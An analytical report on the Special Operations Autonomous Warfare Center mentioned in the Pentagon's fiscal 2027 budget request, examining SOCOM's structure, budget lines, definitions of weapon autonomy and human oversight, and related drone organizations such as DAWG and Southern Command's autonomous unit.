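# The Special Operations Autonomous Warfare Center in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request

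## Special Operations Command, the defense budget and autonomous weapons

In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. In its request, the department mentioned a new Special Operations Autonomous Warfare Center under U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM). The journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *Death by A.I.* that the center would automate targeted killings. On April 29 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command of autonomous warfare", according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling.

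What these statements amount to depends on what SOCOM is, on what a budget request can and cannot do, and on what people in this field mean by "autonomous". (Since September 2025 the department has also gone by the name Department of War, which is the name on its 2026 budget documents.)

### Special Operations Command

SOCOM is the joint headquarters that trains, equips and commands American special operations forces: the Army's Green Berets and Rangers, the Navy's SEALs, the Marine Raiders, the Air Force's special tactics teams, and the aviators, civil affairs and psychological operations troops who work alongside them. Their missions tend to be secret, politically sensitive or unusually dangerous, and range from hostage rescue to training foreign armies.

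Congress created Special Operations Command (SOCOM) after a run of failures. In April 1980, eight servicemen died at a desert landing site during Operation Eagle Claw, a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control of the military lists the operation among several episodes of the early 1980s that some observers blamed on confusion over whether the separate services or the joint commanders were in charge. Congress responded with two laws in 1986. The Goldwater-Nichols Act clarified the chain of command, and the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987 set up a four-star command for special operations and a civilian assistant secretary to supervise the field. SOCOM opened on April 16, 1987, at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida.

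About 70,000 people now belong to U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM). The command's *2026 USSOCOM Fact Book* lists roughly 36,000 of them in the Army's component, 17,000 in the Air Force's, 11,000 in the Navy's and 3,500 in the Marines'. SOCOM's responsibilities grew after September 11, 2001. The executive branch divides missions among the top commands in a classified document called the Unified Command Plan. In 2004 the plan made SOCOM responsible for coordinating military plans against terrorist networks worldwide and, when ordered, for operating against those networks itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2025).

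In the American military, the departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force normally recruit, train and equip forces, and joint commanders use those forces to fight. SOCOM does some of both. According to *Special Operations Forces* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, SOCOM and Cyber Command are the only combatant commands with legal authority to acquire their own equipment. SOCOM's authority covers "special operations-peculiar" equipment, for which the regular services have no common requirement. In a typical case, the Air Force supplies a C-130 transport plane, and SOCOM adds the navigation and weapon systems that make it an AC-130J gunship. SOCOM can also develop weapons that exist nowhere else in the military, and it manages more than 80 unclassified acquisition programs.

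One officer, currently Adm. Frank Bradley, is therefore responsible for special operations doctrine, for the budget proposal, for ranking what the forces need and for buying it. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, civilian secretaries hold acquisition authority. The civilian who oversees SOCOM, the assistant secretary for special operations and low-intensity conflict, has none, and GAO concluded that the office could not oversee SOCOM's programs effectively. Officials from the office and SOCOM disagreed about which meetings and program data the office could access. Thirteen people had held the assistant secretary's job since 2017. SOCOM's reporting system lacked current cost estimates for eight of the nine costly programs that GAO examined.

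*The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions* (Roza, 2026) reports that Hegseth renamed the office in November 2026 and ordered that it receive 100 more staff and $45 million. Its new name, the Office of Strategic Services, comes from the wartime spy and commando agency. Making its head an under secretary would take an act of Congress. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, in *USSOCOM increasingly transforming into its own service, SOF Week reveals* (2026), had already described SOCOM as functioning less like a combatant command than a full military department.

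This purchasing power helps explain why autonomy programs are concentrated at SOCOM. Inside Government Contracts notes that the Pentagon placed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones for the whole military, under SOCOM partly because of SOCOM's flexible buying rules. But regional commanders keep operational control over special operations in their own theaters, and SOCOM mostly supplies them with trained and equipped forces, so a drone that SOCOM buys would ordinarily be used under a regional commander's orders.

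### Joint Special Operations Command

Joint Special Operations Command, or JSOC, is the part of SOCOM that most often runs secret raids. The military established it on October 22, 1980, six months after the failed hostage rescue in Iran, and its headquarters is at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Its broadly worded official mission is to prepare forces and, "when directed," to conduct special operations "against threats to protect the homeland and U.S. interests abroad." The Covington lawyers say more specifically that JSOC handles the military's most sensitive direct action missions. Direct action is the Pentagon's term for short strikes and other small offensive operations to seize, capture, destroy or damage a designated target.

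The best-known units under JSOC are the Army's Delta Force and the Navy's SEAL Team 6. After 2001 they became the main American forces for hunting individuals on the ground. In Iraq a JSOC task force tracked the al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and an air strike killed him in 2006. SEAL Team 6 killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, and Delta Force led the 2019 raid in Syria in which the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died. Some of these missions aim to capture the target. In January 2026 special operations forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, from a guarded compound. The Washington Times (2026) cited that raid as an example of the demand for such troops.

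A targeted killing is the planned use of lethal force against a particular person who is not in custody. Commandos can carry one out with rifles, or a drone crew can do so from another continent. In Pakistan and Yemen, where the CIA ran much of the drone campaign, the United States also made "signature strikes", which fall outside this definition because operators chose people by their pattern of behavior without knowing who they were. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, writes that such strikes sometimes hit people because they were men of military age living in a particular town. The distinction matters for automation because software that matches patterns of behavior can produce targets without establishing their identities, which software that helps to find a named man has to do.

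In military usage, a kill chain is the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. SOCOM's fact book sets its forces the goal of using "asymmetric man-machine teams" to "sense and close kill chains". This shows that SOCOM is interested in using machines in lethal operations, but the goal doesn't specify which steps a machine would perform.

### Combatant commands and sub-unified commands

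A combatant command is one of the top joint headquarters that direct American forces, with a broad, continuing mission and forces from more than one service. Some commands cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, whose area stretches from the waters off California to India's western border. Others, including SOCOM, cover a function. The President gives orders for operations to the Secretary of Defense, who passes them directly to the combatant commander, a four-star officer whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. There were eleven combatant commands in April 2026. On September 30, Hegseth announced a twelfth, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026).

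A sub-unified command is a lasting joint headquarters inside a combatant command, with its own mission or area. United States Forces Korea is the standard regional example. Its parent, Indo-Pacific Command, is based in Hawaii and relies on a commander and staff in Korea who work only on the peninsula. JSOC, inside SOCOM, is a functional example. Both kinds take their authority from the parent command and report to it. The Covington lawyers interpret the choice of this form, rather than a task force or pilot program, as a signal that the military regards a mission as permanent.

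"Center" has no comparable meaning. Special operations forces already include the Naval Special Warfare Center and the Army's John F. Kennedy Special Warfare Center and School, which both mainly provide training. A center could also test equipment or write doctrine, and the Pentagon could give the name to a body that runs operations. The Center's title alone therefore does not show whether it would command anyone, and is no reason to think the Center is the sub-unified command that Hegseth mentioned on April 29.

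### How a budget request becomes money

In the spring of 2026, the President asked Congress for $1,450 billion for defense in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Most accounts round the request to $1.5 trillion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it into $1,100 billion of discretionary money, which Congress has to provide through yearly spending bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money. The administration sought the mandatory money separately, through reconciliation, a special budget procedure under which a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

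The Department of War's *Overview* is one of many documents that present and justify the President's budget. Separate volumes of summary tables list the amounts for operation and maintenance (the running costs of the force), procurement, research and construction. In the justification books, each service or agency explains its lines, usually with the previous year's spending beside the new amount and a few paragraphs on what the money is for. SOCOM's entries are in the defense-wide books, which are separate from those of the Army, Navy and Air Force. For 2027, SOCOM asked for $10.9 billion for operation and maintenance, up from $9.7 billion, and $2.8 billion for procurement, up from $2.5 billion, according to the Special Operations Association of America's article *Special Operations Budget Increase Request Follows Successes*.

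Congress then considers two separate bills. The armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy, creates or forbids programs and organizations, and approves spending levels, but provides no money. The 1986 act that created SOCOM was a law of this type. The appropriations committees write the other bill, and only that bill gives the Pentagon legal authority to draw the yearly discretionary money from the Treasury. Congress can appropriate more than the President asked for, or less, or nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, reports that the Air Force requested $593.5 million for the command's headquarters operations in fiscal 2026 and Congress provided $593.8 million. If the year begins without an appropriation, a stopgap law normally continues the old spending rates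 and bars new programs from starting.

Naming an organization in a budget justification book neither creates nor funds it. Congress can establish an organization by statute. Under section 161 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President establishes combatant commands through the Secretary of Defense. A combatant commander can set up a sub-unified command with the Secretary's approval, and a memo may be enough for anything smaller. A memo has limits, however. In his November order on the Office of Strategic Services, Hegseth could move staff and money that the department already had, but he could not change the rank of the post that Congress had written into law.

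An office can have staff and a budget without its own line in the request, because the Pentagon can fund it from a larger account. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. The Congressional Research Service found no publicly accessible way for Congress to track spending by combatant command directly, since most of it flows through the services. SOCOM has its own budget and is easier to follow than most, but a small center inside its $10.9 billion operating account could still go unnoticed. The center's appearance in the request could mean that it is already operating, that it is a plan awaiting money, or that it is a new name for existing work.

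### Degrees of autonomy, and the human in the loop

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that a crew flies by satellite link from a ground station. SOCOM operates Reapers and requested $75.8 million for them in fiscal 2027, nearly three times its 2026 spending on them. About $48 million of that would go toward making the Reaper a mobile control center for a network of small drones that can search for targets, according to SOAA.

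An automated system follows fixed instructions. When a Reaper loses its satellite link, it flies a route that the crew loaded beforehand, so the crew can know in advance what it will do. A semi-autonomous weapon strikes only what a person has selected. The Reaper's crew picks out a truck on the screen, marks it with a laser and fires a missile that steers itself to the laser spot. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A Reaper would become one if its software searched the camera feed for a certain kind of truck and fired the missile when it found a match. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person or the system selects the target.

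If one of the small drones in the Reaper's network carries a warhead, it is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself in attacking it. The term applies whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An operator may watch through the weapon's camera and steer it into a vehicle, or the weapon may home on its own on anything that matches a stored profile, as Israel's Harpy has done with enemy radars since the 1990s.

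An "autonomous" drone may navigate, avoid obstacles and keep formation without human help, yet have no part in choosing whom to attack. Klippenstein calls "autonomous warfare" a euphemism for automated killing, and argues that a commander's promise to keep humans deciding contradicts the idea of autonomy. That is true only if the autonomy extends to selecting and attacking targets. An organization for autonomous warfare might work on target selection and attack, on flight and sensing, or on all of these.

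A second set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the Reaper's software may propose the truck as a target, but a crew member must approve that engagement before the aircraft fires. With a human on the loop, the software fires by itself, say ten seconds after announcing its choice, unless the crew monitoring it steps in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, either because the designers provided no way to or because jamming has cut the link. An autonomous weapon can therefore have a person on the loop, but putting a person in the loop makes the same aircraft semi-autonomous in practice, however capable its software.

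Officials do not always keep to these distinctions. At a House hearing, in an exchange transcribed by Small Wars Journal, Rep. Jason Crow asked Adm. Bradley whether anyone had decided to allow drones lethal autonomous authority. Bradley replied that his forces use lethal weapons with some autonomy every day, citing infrared-guided missiles as an example. Such a missile is semi-autonomous if a person picked the target. Crow then asked about human control, and Bradley answered, "There is always a human in the kill chain." But a kill chain includes much more than the moment of attack. An officer who sends a loitering munition to search a valley for targets is in the kill chain but may have no say over what it hits. Bradley's answer would therefore be true whether the human was in the loop or out of it.

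Even a person with a real veto may not be able to use it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that on-the-loop oversight collapses in realistic conditions. People tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias), they have little time, and the machine works faster than they can think, so supervision turns into rubber-stamping. Evidence from actual operations is needed to show how often this happens, but the Reaper's case shows how it could. If the crew oversees twenty small armed drones and three of them identify targets in the same ten seconds, the crew has a little over three seconds to judge each target, and any it does not get to will be attacked.

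## What the budget documents and the first report say

Klippenstein published *Death by A.I.* on April 22, 2026, the same week the Pentagon sent its request to Congress. He took the Center's name from the request but did not quote the passage or identify its volume, page or budget line. He also gave no details of the Center's staff, location or start date. No other known published account reproduces the passage, so its exact wording is not established.

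### The Center in the budget books

A new office would most likely get its money from the operation and maintenance account. The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026), the summary table for that account, lists SOCOM's money under eight lines.

| SOCOM line | 2026, $ million | 2027 request, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theater Forces | 3,690.2 | 3,695.9 | +5.7 |
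| Combat Development Activities | 2,478.9 | 2,589.4 | +110.5 |
| Operational Support | 1,646.5 | 1,796.9 | +150.3 |
| Maintenance | 1,365.0 | 1,388.9 | +23.9 |
| Intelligence | 1,283.8 | 1,130.8 | −153.0 |
| Management/Operational Headquarters | 181.0 | 180.7 | −0.3 |
| Cyberspace Activities | 75.5 | 78.5 | +3.0 |
| Professional Development Education | 28.3 | 30.0 | +1.7 |
| All eight lines | 10,749.2 | 10,891.1 | +141.8 |

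None of the budget lines has the Center's name. That fits Klippenstein's report that he found no initial budget for it, though the larger lines could easily include money for a small office.

SOCOM's operating money would grow by about 1.3 percent from 2026, counting the roughly $1.1 billion that SOCOM planned to spend that year from the previous year's reconciliation law. The usual comparison, $10.9 billion against $9.7 billion, overstates the growth because it leaves that money out of the 2026 figure. Only a large new organization would have to take most of the growth in Operational Support or Combat Development Activities, or displace existing work.

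The same table shows the Pentagon building up a joint interagency task force under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose budget line rises from $11.5 million to $431.7 million. The table has no such line for the Center. It also lists $24.6 billion for "Classified Programs" across the defense-wide account, with no breakdown, and some of that money could be for special operations too. Klippenstein calls the special operations budget "mostly classified", but SOCOM's eight totals are public, so that description can apply only to the detail beneath them or to money outside them.

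The opening chapter of the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes plans for autonomous systems and for defenses against drones but does not name the Center. A passing mention would fit better in the justification books or the research and procurement volumes than in a statement of the department's priorities.

The Department of War's construction plans for fiscal 2027 through 2031, which should show any new building for the Center, list nearly 40 SOCOM projects, but none has the Center's name. The closest match is a $34 million "SOF Robotics/Unmanned Systems Operations Facility" at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, where the Marine Raiders are based. Nothing in the entry connects that building with the Center. SOCOM could also house the Center in a building it already has.

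### The claims in *Death by A.I.*

Klippenstein mixes reporting, argument and forecast, often within one paragraph. The table separates them.

| Claim | Kind | Basis in the article |
|---|---|---|
| The request refers to the Center | Documented, through Klippenstein | He reports the name from the request |
| The request contains no initial budget for the Center | Documented, through Klippenstein | His reading of the document |
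| The request cuts money for civilian harm mitigation to zero | Documented, through Klippenstein | His reading of the document |
| The military has used AI for "target detection" in quarterly exercises since 2022 | Reported fact | No exercise or document named |
| Southern Command has its own autonomous command | Documented | A public announcement |
| That command will automate the tracking and killing of drug shipments | Inferred | Southern Command's role in the drug war |
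| The Center will automate targeted killings | Inferred | SOCOM's history and the word "autonomous" |
| The Center does not need a large budget | Inferred | Two decades of existing targeting systems |
| Human approval of strikes will turn into a formality | Inferred | The history of Air Force drones |
| Nobody in Congress has asked about such commands | Reported fact | His own observation, as of April 22 |
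| The budget item will probably pass without a hearing | Predicted | Weak oversight of special operations |
| The public will learn what the Center does only years later | Predicted | The same |

Klippenstein writes in his subheading that the Center "will automate targeted killings," the claim that drew attention. In his opening sentence, he makes the slightly weaker claim that it is a center for "AI-driven missions like targeted assassinations." He attributes neither phrase to the request. He argues that SOCOM's secret units have hunted individuals since 2001 and that those hunts produced working intelligence pipelines, targeting systems and kill chains. In his view, these are still slowed by the time people spend correlating information before an attack, and AI removes that delay. Since "autonomous" means operating without external control, he concludes that a special operations center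 for autonomous warfare will automate the killing.

The history is sound, and the point about speed is plausible. The argument based on the word "autonomous" is much weaker, since the word doesn't have to include choosing targets. SOCOM's record doesn't strengthen that argument, because only a few of its units do manhunting, and Klippenstein gives no evidence that the Center would belong to JSOC or serve it.

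Most of Klippenstein's other evidence concerns the military in general. He quotes Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who once led JSOC, as saying that AI will be "a part of almost everything we do going forward," which would include payroll as well as targeting. He also quotes Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promising during the war with Iran that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Klippenstein expects the military to gradually stop keeping that promise once operations move so fast that human approval delays them. He may well be right, but his argument applies to any organization that uses AI to find targets, and it doesn't show that the Center will be one of them.

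One passage suggests that the Center might instead work on stopping enemy drones and missiles. Klippenstein writes that in Ukraine and Iran the military sees its challenge as "swarms" of low-cost enemy weapons, such as one-way attack drones and simple ballistic missiles, and he presents this as the setting in which the Center will work. A center built to stop such weapons would automate a good deal of shooting, but it would target the weapons in flight rather than particular people.

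Klippenstein has more information about Southern Command, which runs military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The day before his article, *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Southern Command's new command will use autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned platforms to "counter threats across domains." That wording doesn't mention killing, but Klippenstein writes that Southern Command was already "responsible for the shooting part of the drug war." Readers could therefore see what kind of operation the new drones might join, while they had only a name from which to judge the Center.

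The forecast about Congress was partly wrong, because SOCOM's plans did get hearings. Adm. Bradley and Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary who oversees special operations, submitted a joint statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee for April 28, six days after the article appeared. On May 12 a subcommittee heard from the generals and admirals who lead SOCOM's service components, according to a transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Members also discussed autonomy, as in the House exchange between Rep. Crow and Bradley that Small Wars Journal transcribed. But no question about the Center itself is known from these hearings, so Klippenstein may still be right that Congress would pass over it.

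He also calls the Center a "budget line item", but a line item normally has a sum attached, and he reports that the document contained no initial budget. He may have meant only that the Center appears somewhere in the text, in which case Congress would have had no separate amount to approve or strike out. His prediction that the public will learn of the Center's work only after years could not yet be tested by early December 2026, when less than eight months had passed.

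### What else such a center could do

The military has given similar names to organizations whose work is quite different from hunting people. On September 24, 2026, the Navy established a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia, which a reader could easily mistake for a combat unit from its name alone. The Navy's announcement, printed as Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026), describes the center's purpose as speeding up the development, integration and use of robotic systems at sea. The center is supposed to work out how the Navy will use unmanned systems in future battles, and the Navy's top officer, Adm. Daryl Caudle, said it would bring "operational coherence" to the effort, according to Harper (2026), in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*.

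Special operations forces have their own examples. At Fort Bragg, the Army's John F. Kennedy Special Warfare Center and School graduated the first class of its Robotics and Technology Integrators Course on May 29, 2026. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) explains that the course prepares soldiers to deal with friendly and enemy robotic systems. In 2013 the Air Force opened a Special Operations Air Warfare Center, whose name differs from the Center's by one word. It trained airmen, tested equipment and developed doctrine. A brigadier general commanded it from Hurlburt Field in Florida, and it had other sites at Duke Field and at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, according to Sanchez in *AFSOC stands up Air Warfare Center*. A center can therefore have a commander, a headquarters and several bases and still mostly prepare other people to fight.

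These precedents suggest that the center is more likely to work on training, testing and doctrine than Klippenstein allows, though it could still run operations. The budget provides a second, rougher test, because the Pentagon funds each kind of work from a different part of it.

If the Center were a school, SOCOM would need instructors, courses and classrooms. The professional education line is an obvious source of funding, but it grows by only $1.7 million, which might cover a small start. Writing doctrine costs even less. Officers who study how to fight with drones and write manuals need little beyond desks and travel money, and the services pay their salaries from separate personnel accounts. Such a group could exist for years without noticeably changing SOCOM's totals.

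A testing center would need land, airspace, instruments, targets and radio frequencies. Its costs would appear in the budget as research, construction or building repairs, and SOCOM would have to advertise for contractors. If the center bought drones, the purchases would appear in the procurement books, where the Pentagon normally lists quantities and costs. Such a center would also duplicate DAWG's work. The Pentagon put Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in charge of defending against enemy drones, so a SOCOM center in this field would probably adapt the task force's equipment for commandos or train them to use it.

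The budget figures are only weak evidence against Klippenstein's view. A unit that carried out strikes would need aircraft, munitions and money for deployments, but Theater Forces, the largest SOCOM line, is almost flat. If the Center instead built software to speed up the search for people, one might expect the Intelligence line to grow, but it shrinks by 12 percent. However, the Pentagon could buy targeting software centrally, pay for operations from a classified account, or reassign people who already do the work. Klippenstein makes a similar point when he argues that the Center can be cheap because the infrastructure exists. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that the lack of new money isn't evidence for his view, since the budget would look the same if the Center were a small training office.

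### The proving ground in Mississippi

Four weeks after the article, SOCOM advertised a project with a similar name. On May 20, SOFWERX, a Tampa innovation hub that connects the command with companies, posted a notice with SOCOM's Joint Acquisition Task Force. They aimed to create "a state-of-the-art autonomous systems warfare center" at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, according to SOFWERX's *JATF Autonomous Warfare Proving Ground Collaborative Event* (2026).

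The notice describes Stennis as a large shared facility in need of repair, with very few staff to help special operations units use the ranges. In the project's first phase, SOCOM would renovate buildings, set up laboratories and classified spaces, improve access to the water and add equipment for electronic warfare. Staff, training courses and classroom teaching would come later. SOCOM wants to test drones there "from seabed to low earth orbit" and to link the site with other nearby ranges.

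According to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks autonomous warfare proving ground* (2026), SOCOM traced the project to the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" initiative, which directed the command to take the lead in developing unmanned systems. Companies were to meet special operators in mid-July and submit proposals between mid-September and mid-October. SOCOM would then invite the best candidates to pitch their proposals in Tampa.

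A special operations center for testing drones was already under discussion, under a different name, a month before the Pentagon published its budget request. From March 16 to 27, Stennis hosted a demonstration of "collaborative autonomy", in which machines work together, under the heading "Unmanned Testing, Training and Innovation Center". The event page, Liberty Alliance's *Unmanned Testing, Training and Innovation Center (UTTIC)*, advertised a proving ground for unmanned systems and faster training for the military, in terms close to those of the May notice.

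This is the best available candidate for the Center. The same command was behind the May notice, the names nearly match, and a project that began with run-down buildings and hardly any staff could easily appear in a budget document without a dollar amount. But the match is also an inference. The organizers did not use the full name that Klippenstein reported, and they cited the drone initiative, not the budget request, as their authority. SOCOM's construction list has no project in Mississippi, although other accounts could fund renovations.

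Even if the Center is the proving ground, its work would still be closely tied to killing. The May notice calls for more "kinetic impact areas", the parts of a range where live weapons land, so SOCOM evidently means to test armed systems. SOCOM also wants to use the site for the "employment" of unmanned systems, the military term for using them. Everstine's *SOCOM Plans New Autonomous Test Range In Mississippi* reports that SOCOM's commander complained of a constant struggle under current policies both to test new systems and to rehearse missions. Crews could practice at Stennis for a strike on a particular man in another country. In that case, the Center would help prepare targeted killings that a different unit carried out, a serious role but a narrower one than Klippenstein's subheading gives it.

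Klippenstein quotes nobody from SOCOM about the Center, and no public SOCOM statement about a body of that name is known. In the part of their April 28 statement that Small Wars Journal reproduced, Bradley and Anderson discussed autonomy in connection with DAWG and described SOCOM as the only "Joint Force provider" to that group. Hegseth announced a sub-unified command the next day. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon declined to clarify whether he meant Southern Command's new organization.

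## How the plans for an autonomous warfare organization developed

The Center was one of six bodies for autonomous warfare that the Pentagon created, promised or planned between late 2025 and late 2026. Their names are easy to confuse, but they have different parent organizations and jobs.

| Body | Parent | Task | Legal basis | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | SOCOM | Not published | None published | No public account of its opening |
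| DAWG | SOCOM for staff, the drone portfolio manager for missions and money | Testing and integrating autonomous systems for the whole military | Hegseth's authority over the department | In place at midyear; future under AutoWarCom unannounced |
| SAWC | Southern Command | Using drones in Latin America and the Caribbean | Order of Southern Command's commander | Ordered in April, with no start date |
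| Sub-unified command for autonomous warfare | Never named | Never published | A combatant commander's decision, with Hegseth's approval | Accounts conflict on whether it ever existed |
| Drone portfolio manager | Deputy defense secretary | Directing the purchase of most drones | Hegseth's memo of June 29 | Office created; no director named by early August |
| AutoWarCom | None, as a top-level command | Building and sustaining drone forces across the services | Presidential order or statute; new buying powers need Congress | In planning, due to begin work by October 1, 2027 |

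### From Replicator to DAWG

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months. She wanted them to offset China's ability to build more ships, missiles and aircraft than the United States. Replicator was meant to speed up purchases and had no troops of its own. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, did much of the work, and the services received the drones. By most accounts the military had only hundreds of them when the deadline passed in August 2025.

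In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into DAWG, which it placed inside SOCOM. The Covington lawyers at Inside Government Contracts cite SOCOM's flexible buying rules, its speed, and its ability to work across the services as reasons for the placement. They also note that the Pentagon did not make DAWG a sub-unified command. The group had no forces of its own to send into battle.

At a budget briefing in April 2026, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and "orchestration tools", the software that coordinates many machines at once, and gives the companies feedback during the tests. The services would then carry out many of the resulting programs themselves. The budget request Hurst was explaining would raise DAWG's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year.

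In their April statement to the Senate, excerpted by Small Wars Journal, SOCOM's leaders, Adm. Bradley and Assistant Secretary Anderson, called DAWG a "Department of War-led activity" that solves problems for the regional commanders, with SOCOM providing forces. Even before Hegseth reorganized the drone programs in June, then, DAWG drew its people from SOCOM but took its direction largely from the department.

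This history weakens Klippenstein's argument, which infers the Center's purpose from SOCOM's manhunting record. The Pentagon put its largest autonomy effort under SOCOM mainly because the command could buy things quickly, and that effort served the whole military. The Center, unlike DAWG, has "Special Operations" in its name, so it was more likely to serve commandos in particular, though not necessarily in manhunts.

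### Southern Command's organization and Hegseth's promise

On April 21, 2026, Gen. Francis Donovan, the Marine who leads Southern Command, ordered the creation of SAWC. U.S. Southern Command's press release, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), lists two example missions to be carried out with partner countries: disrupting "narcoterrorist and cartel networks" and responding to large natural disasters. Southern Command still had to work with DAWG and the services to find people and equipment before SAWC could start, and Stassis noted that the press release gave no date for it to become operational.

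In March, Donovan had already told the armed services committees that he wanted autonomous systems and teams of people and machines "to greatly increase lethality". A Southern Command spokesperson also cited lethality in an email to DefenseScoop about SAWC, along with better surveillance and help for partner forces. Southern Command was already striking boats that it said carried drugs, so SAWC could take on a combat role soon after it opened, but its aircraft might equally spend most of their time watching the sea. It is unclear from the release and the email how much of the work would be lethal, or whether a person would approve each attack.

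Donovan did not need Congress's approval to create SAWC, because section 164 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets a combatant commander organize the forces in his command. He would have needed the defense secretary's approval to make SAWC a sub-unified command, and Southern Command did not describe it as one.

Eight days later Hegseth promised Congress a sub-unified command. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026), he said the United States had to build better advanced drones than anyone else, produce cheap ones in swarms, and learn to defeat enemy drones. He drew these lessons from Ukraine and the war with Iran. He did not mention special operations or the killing of particular people. When DefenseScoop asked whether he meant SAWC, a Pentagon official referred the reporter back to the testimony.

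The timing suggests that Hegseth meant something other than SAWC. Southern Command had already announced SAWC when he spoke of an announcement still to come. He also described needs of the whole military, while SAWC would work in one region where no enemy has large drone forces. The Covington lawyers allow that he may have meant SAWC was about to receive a higher status. They think it more plausible that SAWC was a regional version of a larger idea, and perhaps an early test of how a national drone command would work with regional ones.

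The lawyers thought the promised command would most likely be placed under SOCOM, because DAWG was already there and a permanent fighting organization beside it could use what DAWG developed. The new command would then be at the same level as JSOC. This argument holds only if Hegseth wanted an operational counterpart to DAWG, which he did not say.

If the lawyers were right, the Center might have been the beginning of that command. Both would have belonged to SOCOM, and news of the two came a week apart. However, one would expect the Pentagon to request money for a permanent headquarters, and Klippenstein found none for the Center. Hegseth did not mention the Center, and no known document describes a plan to turn the Center into the command. A small office for testing or training could have existed alongside a new command without becoming part of it.

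### One manager for the drone programs

The next major order created an office for buying drones. On June 29, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which put one official, who reports directly to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, in charge of nearly all the military's drone programs. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) revealed the memo's contents hours before the Pentagon published it on July 1. The Pentagon had already used this kind of post for missile defense and submarines. About three weeks before Hegseth signed the memo, a Senate committee had proposed that the Pentagon consider a four-star command for robotics.

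The portfolio covers ground robots, most unmanned boats, aerial drones up to about 1,320 pounds, swarming software and defenses against drones. Its manager shares responsibility for underwater drones with the admiral in charge of submarine programs. Most of the biggest aircraft stay with their existing program offices, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Reaper is also too large for the portfolio, but many of the small drones in SOCOM's planned Reaper network would be included.

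Hegseth gave the manager unusual power over that portfolio. The manager can approve a program's move from one stage of development to the next, direct changes to the services' drone budgets, choose which contracting office handles a purchase and stop a system from reaching the troops. The manager also oversees operational testing and the development of tactics, and decides which information about drones and concepts for their use is secret. The office can draw on people and organizations elsewhere in the department, but Hegseth wrote that this authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces," so the manager could not use it to order strikes.

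Hegseth gave DAWG's director a second position under the manager, so DAWG now had two superiors. The manager took over directing DAWG's missions and the budget lines that pay for them. DAWG's staff stayed in SOCOM, but SOCOM lost much of whatever say it had over their work. Hegseth made the same kind of arrangement for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the organization for defense against drones, and widened its job from small unmanned aircraft to drones of every kind.

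The June memo does not mention a sub-unified command. *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*, an August article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, describes this as a change of course from the command Hegseth had promised to a portfolio office. By early August he had not named anyone to run the office, even temporarily. This delayed the office's work, because the memo's deadlines, which range from 30 days for hiring staff to 90 days for a full implementation plan, run from the director's appointment.

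DIU gave a different account in *Autonomous Warfare*, an undated web page that was online in July. The office told companies that its work built on Hegseth's "recent creation of a new sub-unified command for autonomous warfare." It said it would be the command's "commercial engine" and run competitions to choose products. The page does not name the command's parent organization, commander or location.

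On the public evidence, the sub-unified command probably never got beyond the planning stage. In the June memo, Hegseth set out in detail how DAWG, DIU and the drone-defense task force would fit together, and he would have had good reason to include a new command if one existed. DIU's statement deserves some weight because DIU is part of the Pentagon and was well placed to know. But it is weaker evidence than the memo, because it appears in a sales pitch to companies and DIU may have treated Hegseth's April promise as already fulfilled. Hegseth could also have approved a command after June 29 or kept one secret.

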